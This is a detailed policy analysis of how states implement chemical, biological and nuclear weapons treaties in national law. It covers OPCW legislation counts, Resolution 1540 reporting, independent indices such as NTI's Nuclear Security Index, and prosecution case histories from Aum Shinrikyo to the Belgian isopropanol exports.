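Treaty bodies publish figures on how many states have passed the required laws and sent the promised reports. The chemical weapons figures are the most detailed. As of 31 July 2025, 166 of the 193 parties had reported legislation. The OPCW lists 130 of them (67% of all parties) as covering everything on its minimum list and 36 as covering part of it. The other 27 parties had no legislation on record.

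### The seven initial measures

The parties agreed on the minimum list in 2013, because they considered the older criteria obsolete and ineffective. The OPCW calls the items "initial measures". They are the laws that every party needs, even one with no chemical weapons and no plants to declare:

- definitions of the Convention's main terms, such as "chemical weapon" and "precursor";
- controls on scheduled and toxic chemicals, including reports on imports and exports;
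- a ban on the activities that the Convention prohibits;
- penalties for breaking the law;
- criminal jurisdiction over the country's nationals abroad;
- a legal basis for issuing detailed regulations;
- a National Authority.

A state that lacks any one of these is not among the 130 with full coverage, but more states have the criminal ban itself. The OPCW counts 153 parties that fully prohibit private actors from doing what Article I forbids, and 150 with a full set of criminal penalties. About 20 of the 63 countries without full coverage can therefore punish someone for making a chemical weapon. The other 43 have not reported complete penalties, although their prosecutors could often charge a poisoner with murder or assault.

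Fewer parties, 132, have established jurisdiction over their nationals abroad. The easiest measure is naming a National Authority, since a government can often do so without passing a statute. Every party except Somalia has one.

Countries with a chemical industry need further laws. In 2025, 118 parties had reported full rules on access for inspectors, up from 95 in 2013, and 114 had reported licensing of Schedule 1 production, up from 93. Treating these counts as shares of all 193 parties would be misleading, because many parties have no plants to inspect and some of those have passed the rules anyway.

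Full coverage of the initial measures still leaves out much of what a government needs to keep chemicals from people who want weapons. In *NGO Joint Statement*, Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025) urged states to add fuller trade controls, security rules for chemical sites and oversight of research with both peaceful and hostile uses.

### Where the laws are missing

The table gives the OPCW's figures by region. The last column concerns the nerve agents that the parties added to Schedule 1 in 2019.

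| Region | Parties | All initial measures | Some | None on record | 2019 additions in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 52 | 25 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| Asia | 56 | 38 | 11 | 7 | 19 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 18 | 11 | 4 | 17 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 26 | 3 | 0 | 21 |
| Total | 193 | 130 | 36 | 27 | 82 |

More than half of the parties without any recorded law are in Africa, and several others are small island states such as Tuvalu and Tonga. The countries with the largest chemical industries, including China, the United States, Germany, India and Japan, all have full coverage, so the laws apply to well over 67% of the world's chemical production.

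Every state counts equally in this total, but some gaps matter more than others. Libya and Syria, which both once had chemical weapons programmes, are among the 27. After the change of government in Syria in December 2024, the OPCW contacted the new authorities about their duties under the Convention.

### What the 2003 action plan changed

By October 2003, more than six years after the Convention came into force, only about a third of the parties had laws in all the areas that the OPCW then checked. That month the parties adopted an action plan on national implementation, which gave governments until November 2005 to enact the missing laws and asked them to send the OPCW the full texts. The OPCW's lawyers could then compare a statute with the treaty instead of relying on a government's description of it. The plan also asked experienced parties to help the others.

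Many states missed the deadline, and the plan set no penalty for doing so. The parties repeated the request for mutual help in five decisions between 2004 and 2009. In the last one, they also asked for the annual reports that provide the current figures.

The number of parties with comprehensive laws roughly doubled in the decade after the plan, from about 50 in 2003 to 107 in 2013. The comparison is inexact because the criteria changed in 2013. It is also hard to say how much of the rise was due to the plan, since Resolution 1540, adopted six months later, required every state to pass many of the same laws.

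### About two states a year

Since 2013 the criteria have stayed the same, so the trend is easier to measure. Full coverage rose from 107 parties to 130 in twelve years:

(130 − 107) ÷ 12 ≈ 1.9 parties a year

The pace has hardly changed. VERTIC (2019) reported to the parties' annual conference that 74 of them still lacked full coverage, so 119 had it. The number rose by 12 in the first six years and by 11 in the next six. At this rate, the last of the remaining 63 would finish in about 2058, which is probably optimistic because the states that found the task easy have already done it.

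In the year to July 2025 the total rose by two, with the addition of the Philippines and Samoa, both in Asia. The OPCW reclassified them after considering their latest submissions and reviewing what it knew of their legal systems, so part of the increase may come from better information about laws that already existed.

Bills in progress often do not become law. Of the 74 states that VERTIC counted in 2019, 57 were working towards government approval of a bill and six had sent one to the legislature. By 2025 the number without full coverage had fallen by only 11, so most of those bills had probably stalled. The OPCW now lists drafts in 25 of the 27 countries with no recorded law. Three of them, the Gambia, Niger and Somalia, have abandoned their drafts and plan to start again.

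### The reasons governments give

Governments have told the OPCW why their laws are late. Some have more pressing problems. In other countries, an election replaces the ministers and members of parliament whom officials had persuaded, and the officials have to start again. Ministries may disagree about a bill or not know about it. Staff leave, and their successors cannot find the files. A few countries report that they have nobody with the technical expertise to draft the law.

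Only the last of these is a shortage of legal skill, and model laws have been available for years. Some wealthy countries also lack full coverage. Andorra, Iceland and San Marino are the three in the Western group, and the OPCW attributes their difficulty to priorities. A small state with no chemical industry and no history of chemical attacks has little domestic reason to give a bill parliamentary time.

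Governments gave these explanations to the body that monitors them, so they may have left out less flattering ones, such as indifference. But the OPCW appears to accept that the obstacle is often political. At a conference in April 2025, delegates from 23 African states used role-play to practise arguing for legislation. In July, three members of the Marshall Islands parliament visited The Hague to discuss their country's draft bill, under a programme for states close to adopting a law.

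### Updating a law: the 2019 additions to Schedule 1

A state also has to keep its law current. The additions to Schedule 1 are a good test of this because they became binding on every party on the same day in June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW knew of 82 parties where the additions had taken effect domestically and 12 that were still amending their rules. The other 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW that they had.

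Missing legislation explains only part of this. At least 36 of the parties with full coverage had neither confirmed the update nor reported that it was under way. All 23 East European parties had the seven initial measures, but only 12 had confirmed the update.

How easily a country can adopt changes to the schedules depends largely on how its law is drafted. Some countries reprint the schedules in a statute, so a change may need a vote in parliament. Others put them in regulations or a national control list, which a ministry can usually amend more quickly. Laws that refer to the schedules in the Convention may need no amendment. In a country with an outdated list, the licensing and reporting rules for Schedule 1 may not apply to the new agents.

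These were the first changes to the schedules since governments agreed the Convention in the early 1990s. A treaty that regulated AI models by training compute would probably need to revise its thresholds far more often, as developers find ways to get the same performance from less compute. Many national laws that copied the thresholds would soon be out of date. Legislatures could avoid this by referring directly to the treaty's current threshold, though some constitutions limit how far a legislature can let an international body change domestic law.

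### Reports under Resolution 1540

The 1540 Committee had received at least one report under Resolution 1540 from 185 of the 193 UN members by March 2022, when Mozambique had sent its first. The total was the same four years later.

Follow-up reports are rare. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025) counts 539 reports of all kinds since 2004, or just under three for each of the 185 states that have reported. Only two states had sent additional information in the 16 months since the previous briefing. The 185 would include a state that described its laws in 2005 and has sent nothing since.

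Few states have said what they will do next. According to the 1540 Committee, 39 had filed voluntary action plans by November 2025, up from 38 in its March 2023 briefing. By March 2026, 157 states had taken the much easier step of naming an official as a point of contact.

Reporting is a burden for small administrations. By August 2025, 11 states had asked the 1540 Committee for direct help with writing a report or an action plan. Twenty-four had outstanding requests for other kinds of assistance, though some states may appear in both groups.

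The 1540 Committee is collecting newer information for its 2027 review and invited states to send updates to their matrices of national measures by the end of May 2026. The Committee's *1540 Matrices* carry a disclaimer that they do not prejudge any discussion of whether a state complies with its obligations.

Counts of particular laws can be more informative than counts of reports. Resolution 1540 has required export controls since 2004, but UNODA noted in 2026 that only six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, had enacted national export control legislation. The other five may control some exports through customs law or other general statutes, but large gaps may remain even though nearly every government in the region has sent a report.

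### The thinner record on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the OPCW's annual assessment, so there is no official count of parties with adequate laws to compare with the figure of 130 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Parties to the biological convention disclose information about their laws mainly through the annual confidence-building forms and the matrices for Resolution 1540.

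In recent years, a little over half of the nearly 190 parties have sent an annual return, up from well under half for most of the Convention's history. But a return is weak evidence of a working law, because a state can tick a box to declare that it has nothing to report, or nothing new since the previous year. A state that sends no return may still have a good statute, as some parties treat the exchange as a low priority.

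### How the chemical figures are made

The OPCW's totals come mainly from what governments report about themselves. On 17 March 2025, its secretariat sent every party a set of tables to fill in, and 136 replied. For the other 57, the secretariat generally reused the status from earlier years.

Some entries are very old. The OPCW lists Niue and Kiribati as having full coverage based on information last updated in 2010, and the Comoros and Lesotho based on information from 2011 and 2012 respectively. All four entries predate the 2013 criteria that the countries are listed as meeting. Equatorial Guinea's draft law has been "under development" since at least 2007, when its entry was last updated.

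The secretariat checks the replies as well as counting them. It has the texts of some or all of the relevant laws from 159 parties, follows up on answers that conflict with earlier ones, and reviews statutes when a government asks. In the latest year it commented on drafts or existing laws from six states. These checks can reveal a missing definition or penalty, but only in laws the secretariat has received.

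Some of the 27 parties listed as having "no legislation" have told the OPCW that they have no law, while others have not provided the information. Only nine of the 27 answered the 2025 request. The OPCW evidently has other sources for some of the rest, since it records 2025 updates for Chad and Mozambique, which did not reply. The label is probably right for most of the 27, but a country's criminal code may contain a relevant offence that its National Authority has never reported. Several governments admit that they have no complete overview of their own laws on the subject.

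Changes in reporting also affect the trend. Only 53 states replied in both 2014 and 2015, compared with 140 in 2024, so some of the apparent progress since 2013 may be older laws that came to light later. Some governments, however, have recently reported fewer measures than before, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping.

In 2013 the OPCW credited 177 parties with full rules for the initial declarations of relevant industrial facilities, the reports on industry that a state makes after joining. By 2025 the number had fallen to 159, while nearly every other measure had spread to more countries. Taken literally, the drop means that 18 countries lost these rules.

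The 2013 figure is more likely to be wrong. Only 142 parties had reported any implementing legislation that year, so 177 could hardly have had a law on this one point. Perhaps the earlier count included states that had sent a declaration without a law requiring companies to supply the data. Even the 2025 figure is higher than the 126 parties the OPCW lists as having one or more industrial measures. The decline is poor evidence that governments are repealing their controls, but some of the columns need to be interpreted carefully.

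### Having a law, reporting it and enforcing it

A count of reported laws can miss laws that governments never reported and include laws that nobody applies. For example, a count of statutes would have included the United States from 1998, although its companies had no reporting rules to follow until the end of 1999.

None of the headline figures measures enforcement, such as how many inspectors a ministry employs, how many licences it refused or how many people it prosecuted. A country with no prosecutions may have had no offenders, or its police may not have looked for any. UNODA reports that officials at the export control forum in Manila in March 2026 thought control lists and licensing procedures were no longer enough to judge a system by. They thought governments should also look at how early the system identifies risks and how well institutions follow their own compliance procedures.

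Annual declarations come closer to showing whether a law works, because governments usually need data from companies to complete them. By the deadline of 31 March 2026, 66 parties with activities to declare had submitted their declarations of past activities for 2025, and six more had reported that they had nothing to declare (OPCW, 2026). The year before, 69 parties with declarable activities met the deadline.

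An on-time declaration shows that a state has an office that can obtain figures from firms and send them to The Hague. The figures may still be incomplete, since any plant that a firm hides from its government will also be missing from the declaration. A missing declaration does not prove that a law has failed, because a country without relevant industry may have nothing to send.

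## Independent scores and statistical studies of implementation

Official counts of laws and reports depend largely on what governments tell treaty bodies. Some outside organisations read the laws themselves, and a few of these publish an index that combines many facts about a country into one score. The two most detailed indices cover nuclear security and export controls.

### The Nuclear Security Index

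NTI (2026) released the seventh edition of its Nuclear Security Index on 15 September 2026. It produces the index with Economist Enterprise, a research business of the Economist Group. One of the index's rankings covers the 22 countries that hold at least 1 kg of weapons-usable plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and rates how well they guard it against theft.

Each country gets a score from 0 to 100 in five categories, which NTI describes as quantities and sites, security and control measures, global norms, domestic commitments and capacity, and risk environment. The second category covers what the state requires of plant operators, such as guards, inventories and staff checks. The fourth includes laws under Resolution 1540 and the amended Physical Protection Convention. The last covers conditions such as corruption and armed conflict. The overall score is a weighted sum:

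overall score = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₃C₃ + w₄C₄ + w₅C₅

Here C is a category score and w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. If a category has a weight of 0.2, a country that gains ten points in it gains two points overall. A panel of nuclear security experts advises on the weights, and users of the 2023 edition could adjust them to see how the ranking changed.

Economist Impact (2023), which did the research for the previous edition, broke the theft ranking into 74 smaller questions and made as many of them as possible yes-or-no. For example, a country got one point if its regulations or licence conditions required nuclear facilities to have protection against cyberattack, and zero otherwise. Another team reading the same regulations should reach the same answer. But a rule earns the same point whether inspectors check compliance every month or everyone ignores it, and the researchers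 did not assess individual sites.

Secrecy also affects the scores. If a government published no rules and did not answer questions, the researchers gave it a zero or used a substitute measure, such as the sophistication of the country's military operations where the army guards the material. Economist Impact argues that secretive states should score low because secrecy reduces other countries' confidence. That is reasonable, but a low score may therefore reflect either unpublished rules or missing ones.

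NTI's *What the data shows* reports that Australia scored highest in the 2026 results, with 92, and North Korea lowest, with 25. The United States fell ten points to 66, the largest drop for any country between editions, mainly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses private nuclear plants, lost independence after three executive orders in 2025. The United States is still a party to the amended Convention, so a count of ratifications would show no change.

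The index also covers some duties that the Convention states plainly. NTI found that 16 parties had not named a competent authority to carry out the treaty. Among the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities, only 20 require a combination of background checks, drug tests and psychological assessment for staff, and seven do not require operators to screen people before hiring them.

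Some of NTI's headline findings depend on how strict its criteria are. Its summary states that most governments that have pledged to secure radioactive sources have not turned the pledge into national law. This is correct only if partial laws do not count, because 148 countries have made the main pledge and only 54 of the 176 countries and areas surveyed have no security requirements for sources. At least 94 of the 148 must therefore have some requirements in force.

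### The Peddling Peril Index

The Institute for Science and International Security, a non-profit in Washington, scores export controls in its Peddling Peril Index. The index grew out of a workshop the institute held in 2015, where law enforcement officials, congressional staff and other experts could not agree on where global trade controls were weak. *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024), the fourth edition, rates 200 countries, territories and other entities on 104 indicators, for a maximum of 1,300 points. The table shows the share of available points that all 200 together earned in each group of indicators.

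| Group of indicators | Share of points earned |
|---|---|
| Legislation | 63% |
| International commitment | 58% |
| Ability to monitor and detect trade | 54% |
| Adequacy of enforcement | 42% |
| Ability to prevent proliferation financing | 30% |

Governments did much better on legislation than on enforcement. This may be because some pass laws and then neglect them, or because the enforcement tests are harder to pass, so the two figures do not measure how many laws go unenforced.

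The weights affect the scores here too. A plain average of the five percentages is 49%, but the average country scored 579 points, or 45% of the total, because financing and enforcement count most. Albright and colleagues acknowledge that debates about trade controls have not traditionally included financing. Someone who considered financing peripheral could reasonably give most countries a higher score.

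The average rose by 33 points from the 2021 edition, and the number of countries with at least 1,000 points went from six to 20. Over the same period, Morocco was the only country to join the group whose export laws cover both specialised nuclear goods and "dual-use" goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. That group has 76 members, whereas 185 states have reported to the 1540 Committee. Most of the recent improvement must have come from other indicators, and the largest percentage gains were in financing and international commitment.

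The index also sorts countries into three tiers: those that can supply important parts of a weapons programme, those that smugglers might use as a transit point, and the rest. The tiers partly compensate for a limitation of official counts, which weight every state equally. Potential suppliers score considerably higher on average than countries in the other two tiers.

### Biological weapons laws

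Independent scores are less developed for the biological convention. Each party relies on its own resources to judge the others, according to *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The British government has argued that compliance depends more on "transparency, insight and candour" than on counting objects such as fermenters.

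One alternative is to have lawyers read the statutes. VERTIC published a report on national laws under the Biological Weapons Convention in 2016, and a brief in 2022 on how courts enforce the biological and chemical statutes. Lawyers can find a narrow definition or a missing penalty that a yes-or-no question would miss. But some faults appear only when a prosecutor uses the law. VERTIC reported in 2018 that an error in the American biological weapons law had led to criminal charges being dropped, and in 2020 that the error had been corrected. The United States would have received full marks throughout on a checklist question about whether it had a criminal ban.

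NTI, Economist Enterprise and Brown University produce the Global Health Security Index, which had worldwide editions in 2019 and 2021 and an African edition in 2026. It rates preparedness for health threats in general, so a country could raise its overall score by detecting outbreaks faster while leaving its pathogen laboratories unlicensed. The answers to its questions on biosecurity (protecting dangerous organisms from theft and misuse) are therefore more useful than the total score for assessing implementation of Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention.

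### India's official status and its outside score

India scores 37 in the 2026 nuclear theft ranking, which puts it 20th of 22, ahead of only Iran and North Korea. It looks stronger in the official records. The OPCW lists it as having all the initial measures against chemical weapons, and it has joined the amended Physical Protection Convention.

The chemical listing is unrelated to how India guards plutonium, so a country can have a good record under one treaty and a poor one under another. India's nuclear record also has gaps that a list of ratifications would not show. India is one of five countries with nuclear material or facilities that have joined the amended Convention but have not sent the IAEA the required report on their laws. NTI also found no Indian regulation requiring nuclear facilities to keep inventory records, and none requiring insider-threat awareness programmes for staff.

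India loses other points for reasons that have little to do with its legal duties. The index marks countries down for growing stocks, and India has been adding both plutonium and highly enriched uranium, but the Convention does not limit how much a state may hold. Corruption and conflict also lower a country's score, although they are not breaches of the treaty. An inventory rule that India had issued but kept secret might not have earned any credit.

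India's score of 37 is therefore a poor measure of compliance, since it combines broken commitments with dangerous circumstances. The individual answers are more useful because a diplomat could ask India for the missing report or an inventory rule, but would achieve little by asking it to raise its score.

### Which countries adopt controls

Scores for many countries also allow statistical comparisons. There are three common explanations for why some governments control private actors better than others: they have more capable administrations, they face a greater threat, or other countries press them to act.

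The evidence linking implementation to state capacity is the most consistent. Economist Impact reported that scores in the 2023 theft ranking correlated well with the World Bank's measure of regulatory quality. In the Peddling Peril Index, developed countries scored higher than developing ones. The Stimson Center describes a survey that in 2020 reached the officials whom 105 states had named as contacts for Resolution 1540. It received 34 replies, and many respondents found reporting difficult or were unclear about their role. Those who did not reply may well have been struggling more.

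These findings are weaker than they look. The nuclear index includes effective governance and corruption in its score, so some of its correlation with regulatory quality results from how the score is calculated. A better test would use only the index's category on security measures. The export control averages are hard to interpret because rich countries tend to have both capable officials and industries that make sensitive goods. To separate the effects of officials and industry, a researcher would have to compare countries with similar incomes but different industries.

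In the 2026 theft ranking, the nine countries with nuclear weapons average 54 points and the other 13 average 76. If threat were the main reason governments tighten their rules, the countries with the most to guard might be expected to score highest. In 2023, more peaceful countries also tended to score higher. But the index deducts points for large stocks and for conflict, and nuclear-armed states publish less about their security, so these comparisons cannot show whether a threat makes a government tighten its rules.

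The effect of outside pressure is even harder to isolate. Seventeen countries attended the 2022 review conference of the amended Physical Protection Convention as observers, and seven of them have since ratified it. Attending may have persuaded them, or they may have come because they were already preparing to join. Resolution 1540 is harder still to study because it bound every UN member on the same day, leaving no exempt countries to compare with the rest. A researcher can compare laws before and after 2004, but the attacks of 2001 and the exposure of the Khan network had also given governments reasons to legislate.

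Economists have had more success in measuring how export controls affect trade. *Export controls work differently when trading partners act together* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a working paper by Jingting Fan, Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão, who combined American control lists and licensing data with a model of production and trade. They estimate that controls applied together by several supplier countries reduce a targeted country's imports of the controlled goods substantially more than American controls alone. This supports the case for wide membership of any control system, since a buyer refused in one country can try another. However, the result comes from a modelled comparison and concerns goods rather than weapons. The lost imports might have been for civilian use, such as in a car factory, and official trade figures miss much of what is smuggled.

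### What a better measure would record

None of these scores comes close to showing whether a law has stopped anyone. Records of what officials do with the law would be better evidence, and governments hold most of them already. American law requires the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report* to address how export controls affect threats to national security. The Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), a bulletin on trade controls, noted an American act requiring yearly reports to Congress on applications for dual-use export licences, and a Dutch foreign ministry report on dual-use exports. A treaty could ask every party for a short annual return with the same few figures:

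- the number of firms and laboratories known to hold controlled items, and how many of them inspectors visited;
- licence applications received, refused and granted with conditions;
- violations found, and how long firms took to correct them;
- investigations opened, prosecutions brought and penalties imposed.

Totals of refused export applications and of prosecutions are equally hard to interpret on their own. The number of refusals has to be compared with the number of applications, since ten refusals could be half of all applications or a tiny fraction of them. A low refusal rate could mean that officials approve everything, or that exporters have learned not to apply for doubtful sales.

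Random inspections would remove some of this ambiguity. Suppose a country has 200 licensed laboratories, and inspectors pick 40 at random and find that six cannot account for their stocks. That is 15% of the sample, which suggests about 30 laboratories nationwide, with a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. If the inspectors had chosen the 40 because of tip-offs, they could infer little about the other 160 from the same six failures.

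Random inspections can cover only sites that inspectors know about, so detecting hidden activity requires a different test. An official could pose as an unlicensed customer, try to buy a controlled chemical from a sample of suppliers, and record how many refuse or call the police. Nuclear regulators do something similar when they have a mock attack force test a plant's guards. NTI found that only 12 countries require both regular exercises of this kind and realistic, threat-based evaluations. A government would have good reason to keep the results for a particular plant secret, but it could publish the national pass rate without revealing which plants are vulnerable.

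A new treaty on AI developers could require these figures in its reporting forms from the start. Officials would then have to report how many developers they had inspected and what they had found, as well as submit the text of the law.

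## Case histories: what private actors did and what the law could do about it

Counts and scores rate a country's rules in general, but a case history can show which law, if any, a prosecutor was able to use against something a person or company did. Five cases have tested national laws on chemical and nuclear weapons. The oldest began in the 1980s, before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, and the most recent ended in convictions in Antwerp in 2019.

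### Aum Shinrikyo: making sarin was not yet a crime

On 20 March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The sect had already killed people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994.

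The Tokyo authorities registered Aum as a religious corporation in 1989, which gave it tax advantages and made officials wary of interfering. Aum bought chemicals and equipment through its own companies and built a sarin plant on its land near Mount Fuji.

At the time, no Japanese law made it a crime to make or possess sarin. Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but had not ratified it, and the treaty was not yet in force. In November 1994 police scientists identified traces of sarin in soil from near the sect's compound. If possession had been an offence, that finding might have been enough for a search warrant. Instead, investigators had to connect the traces to the Matsumoto killings or some other crime. They had at first suspected a Matsumoto resident who was himself a victim. The police finally planned a raid because of a kidnapping in Tokyo, and carried it out two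 days after the subway attack.

The missing offence was only part of the problem. Murder and preparation for murder were both crimes, and prosecutors later brought the preparation charge over the sarin plant. But police were reluctant to investigate a religious body, and separate prefectural forces each held part of the evidence.

Aum's work on biological weapons is a useful comparison with its chemical programme because Japan did have a law against biological weapons. CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) examines both programmes. *National Implementation Measures* (Pearson and Sims, 1998) records that by 1992 Japan had reported legislation on biological weapons and on exports of pathogens. The sect tried to make biological weapons anyway and failed because of its own technical mistakes. The police did not know about the attempts.

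Soon after the attack, in April 1995, the Japanese parliament passed two statutes. One implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Japan ratified that September. The other punished making or possessing sarin or similar substances with up to seven years in prison, even if the person had not planned an attack. Later reforms gave officials more oversight of religious corporations, let police forces investigate across prefectural boundaries, and allowed surveillance of groups that had committed mass murder. Courts convicted Aum's leaders mainly of murder, and Japan executed 13 members in 2018.

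Pearson and Sims concluded that the attack showed the importance of criminal laws on chemical and biological weapons. The case supports that conclusion for chemical weapons, since a ban on possession lets police act before anyone is hurt. But the police still have to suspect the right people and be willing to search them.

### The A. Q. Khan network: a factory that broke no law

A. Q. Khan's nuclear sales network bought many of its parts from ordinary engineering firms. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American official, told a congressional hearing in 2007 that such trade is often not explicitly illegal but exploits loopholes in export rules (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *A.Q. Khan's Nuclear Wal-Mart*, 2007). The hearing's chairman said the network involved at least 30 companies and middlemen in ten countries. A South African official quoted by Albright in *Nuclear Black Markets* put the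 number of countries at 30 to 40.

One of these firms was SCOPE, a precision engineering company near Kuala Lumpur with about 30 permanent staff. In October 2003 a search of the ship *BBC China* in the Italian port of Taranto led to the seizure of five containers bound for Libya, which held centrifuge parts in boxes with SCOPE's logo. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published an account of the order. B. S. A. Tahir, a Dubai businessman who worked with Khan, had offered SCOPE a contract worth about 13 million ringgit and said that the parts were for the oil and gas industry. He sent a consultant, Urs Tinner, to the factory. Tinner took back each drawing once a part was finished and erased the copies on the company's computer. He told the staff that this was to protect trade secrets, and they believed him.

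Official experts might not have noticed anything either. Malaysia's nuclear regulator could not be certain from photographs that the seized parts belonged to a centrifuge. The aluminium was not a controlled material. Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Act did not cover such parts, and the police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law. They did not arrest Tahir, and the police chief said he was free to leave the country, according to Fox News' *Confessed Nuclear Black Marketeer Freed*. The government detained him a few months later under the Internal Security Act, which did not require a criminal charge, and released him in 2008.

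The Malaysian police had an obvious interest in clearing a local company. But Fitzpatrick agreed that the network's activities broke no laws in some of the countries Khan used.

Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted two months after the police report, gave every state a duty to close this gap. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive export control law until 2010, and American political and economic incentives and a change of prime minister probably contributed more to its passage than the resolution did. In July 2025 officials used the law's clause on unlisted items, without needing a new statute, to restrict exports of advanced AI chips that might be used in weapons programmes, as described in Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025).

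Prosecutors in other countries had suitable laws but often struggled to use them. Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, went on trial in Mannheim in 2006, but the court threw out the case after finding that the government had withheld documents, according to DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia*. The most serious charge still available, under Germany's War Weapons Control Act, carried up to 15 years, but the authorities could not show that he had knowingly taken part in Libya's weapons programme. In October 2008 he admitted illegal exports in a plea bargain and received five and a half years. He was expected to serve no more time, according to Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate*, because his years in custody and on trial would count towards the sentence.

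Much of the difficulty was in getting evidence across borders. Time reported that Malaysia refused to let Tahir travel to Germany to testify. The court could not accept his written statement because German law entitles a defendant to cross-examine accusers. South Africa would not send two other witnesses, and American and British intelligence agencies were reluctant to share what they knew. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material requires its parties to help each other with evidence, but it would have been of little use here because centrifuge parts are not nuclear material.

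The Swiss case against Urs Tinner, his brother Marco and their father Friedrich was further complicated because the three had also worked for the CIA. The Swiss government destroyed files on their work for the network, and the United States lobbied it not to indict them. They eventually pleaded guilty to breaking the War Materiel Act by helping Libya's nuclear weapons programme. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* argues that the plea bargain chiefly benefited the United States, because a full trial would probably have exposed US secrets. In 2012 a Swiss court sentenced Urs to 50 months, Marco to 41 months and Friedrich to a suspended two years. DW reported that all three left the courtroom free because they had already served enough time in custody.

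Sentences elsewhere were also light in practice. In South Africa, the engineers Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges received suspended terms of 18 and 13 years under plea agreements. Geiges, who was seriously ill, admitted five charges under the country's weapons of mass destruction and nuclear energy laws, according to Expatica (2008). In the Netherlands, Henk Slebos and two of his companies were convicted in 2005 of exporting goods without a licence to a buyer linked to Khan's laboratory. Slebos was sentenced to one year, eight months of it suspended, and he and the companies were fined a total of €197,500, according to *Key Khan network middleman convicted* (Slijper, 2005). After a later verdict, the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel (2009) pointed out that the authorities had known about his dealings with Khan since the late 1970s.

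Pakistan put Khan under house arrest but never tried him. By 2007 only a handful of the 40 or so people publicly named as his associates were in prison. Fitzpatrick said investigators were confident that none of those named was still in the business, but less sure about associates who had never been identified. Intelligence work had shut down the network, but the courts had done little to deter others from starting another.

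### Frans van Anraat: convicted after the weapons had been used

Frans van Anraat was a Dutch trader who bought large quantities of thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor, from the United States and Japan between 1984 and 1988, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. He resold it through several companies. He delivered at least 1,160 tons to Saddam Hussein's government, according to Disarmament Insight (2009). His conviction concerned mustard gas attacks that Iraq carried out in 1987 and 1988.

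The Chemical Weapons Convention did not yet exist, so Dutch prosecutors could not charge him under a national law based on it. They charged him instead with complicity in genocide and war crimes. They brought the war crimes charge under the Dutch Wartime Offences Act, which punished violations of the laws and customs of war. In December 2005 a court in The Hague acquitted him of the genocide charge because the evidence did not show he had known that Iraq would use the chemical to destroy the Kurdish population. It convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years.

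An appeal court raised van Anraat's sentence to 17 years in 2007, to warn other suppliers that they too would face "prosecution and long-term prison sentences". The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2009 but took six months off the sentence because the proceedings had taken so long. It relied partly on the fact that he kept supplying Iraq after the 1988 gas attack on Halabja, which killed about 5,000 people, according to JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009). NJCM's *Supreme Court of The Netherlands* explains that the appeal court disallowed his victims' claims for damages because they were too complicated for a criminal trial.

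Van Anraat then took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. According to the International Crimes Database's summary, the court rejected his application because, when he made the sales, using chemical weapons in war was already a crime under customary international law, which binds states through general practice, without a treaty.

A state without a chemical weapons statute can therefore still punish a supplier. But the prosecutors had to tie the charge to a war crime and prove what van Anraat knew. The final verdict came 21 years after his last sales. Under a law implementing the Convention, police could act against a knowing supplier before anyone used the weapon.

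### The Belgian exporters: a breach in a country with full legislation

The OPCW lists Belgium among the countries that have all the basic laws against chemical weapons. Three companies there nevertheless made 24 deliveries of chemicals to Syria and Lebanon between May 2014 and December 2016. Some of the deliveries contained isopropanol, a common solvent and disinfectant that can also be used to make sarin. Since September 2013, the European Union had required a licence to export high-purity isopropanol to Syria, and the companies had none.

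Isopropanol is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules, so the treaty's declarations would not have drawn attention to the sales. The licensing rule came from European sanctions, which bind companies directly. Like any licensing rule, it depended on exporters applying for licences or customs officers noticing when they had not. The New Arab's *Belgian firms face prosecution over chemical exports to Syria* reported that, according to a Belgian finance ministry spokeswoman, the shipping documents had not listed isopropanol. VRT NWS's *Flemish companies exported chemicals to Syria* reported that customs noticed the exports only after the goods had reached Syria.

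The Belgian magazine Knack and the Syrian Archive, a group that documents the war, made the case public in April 2018. Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018) explains that their evidence came from a United Nations trade database and freedom of information requests, and that Belgian customs confirmed it. The 96 tonnes covers shipments to Syria alone, while the 168 tonnes quoted in other reports includes shipments to Lebanon.

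AAE Chemie, the supplier, said it had traded with private Syrian partners for 20 years and had not known it needed a licence (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Belgian firms prosecuted over Syria chemical exports*). That may be true, and there is no public proof that the solvent reached a weapons programme. But prosecutors in an export case do not have to prove that it did, so such cases are much easier to win than one like van Anraat's.

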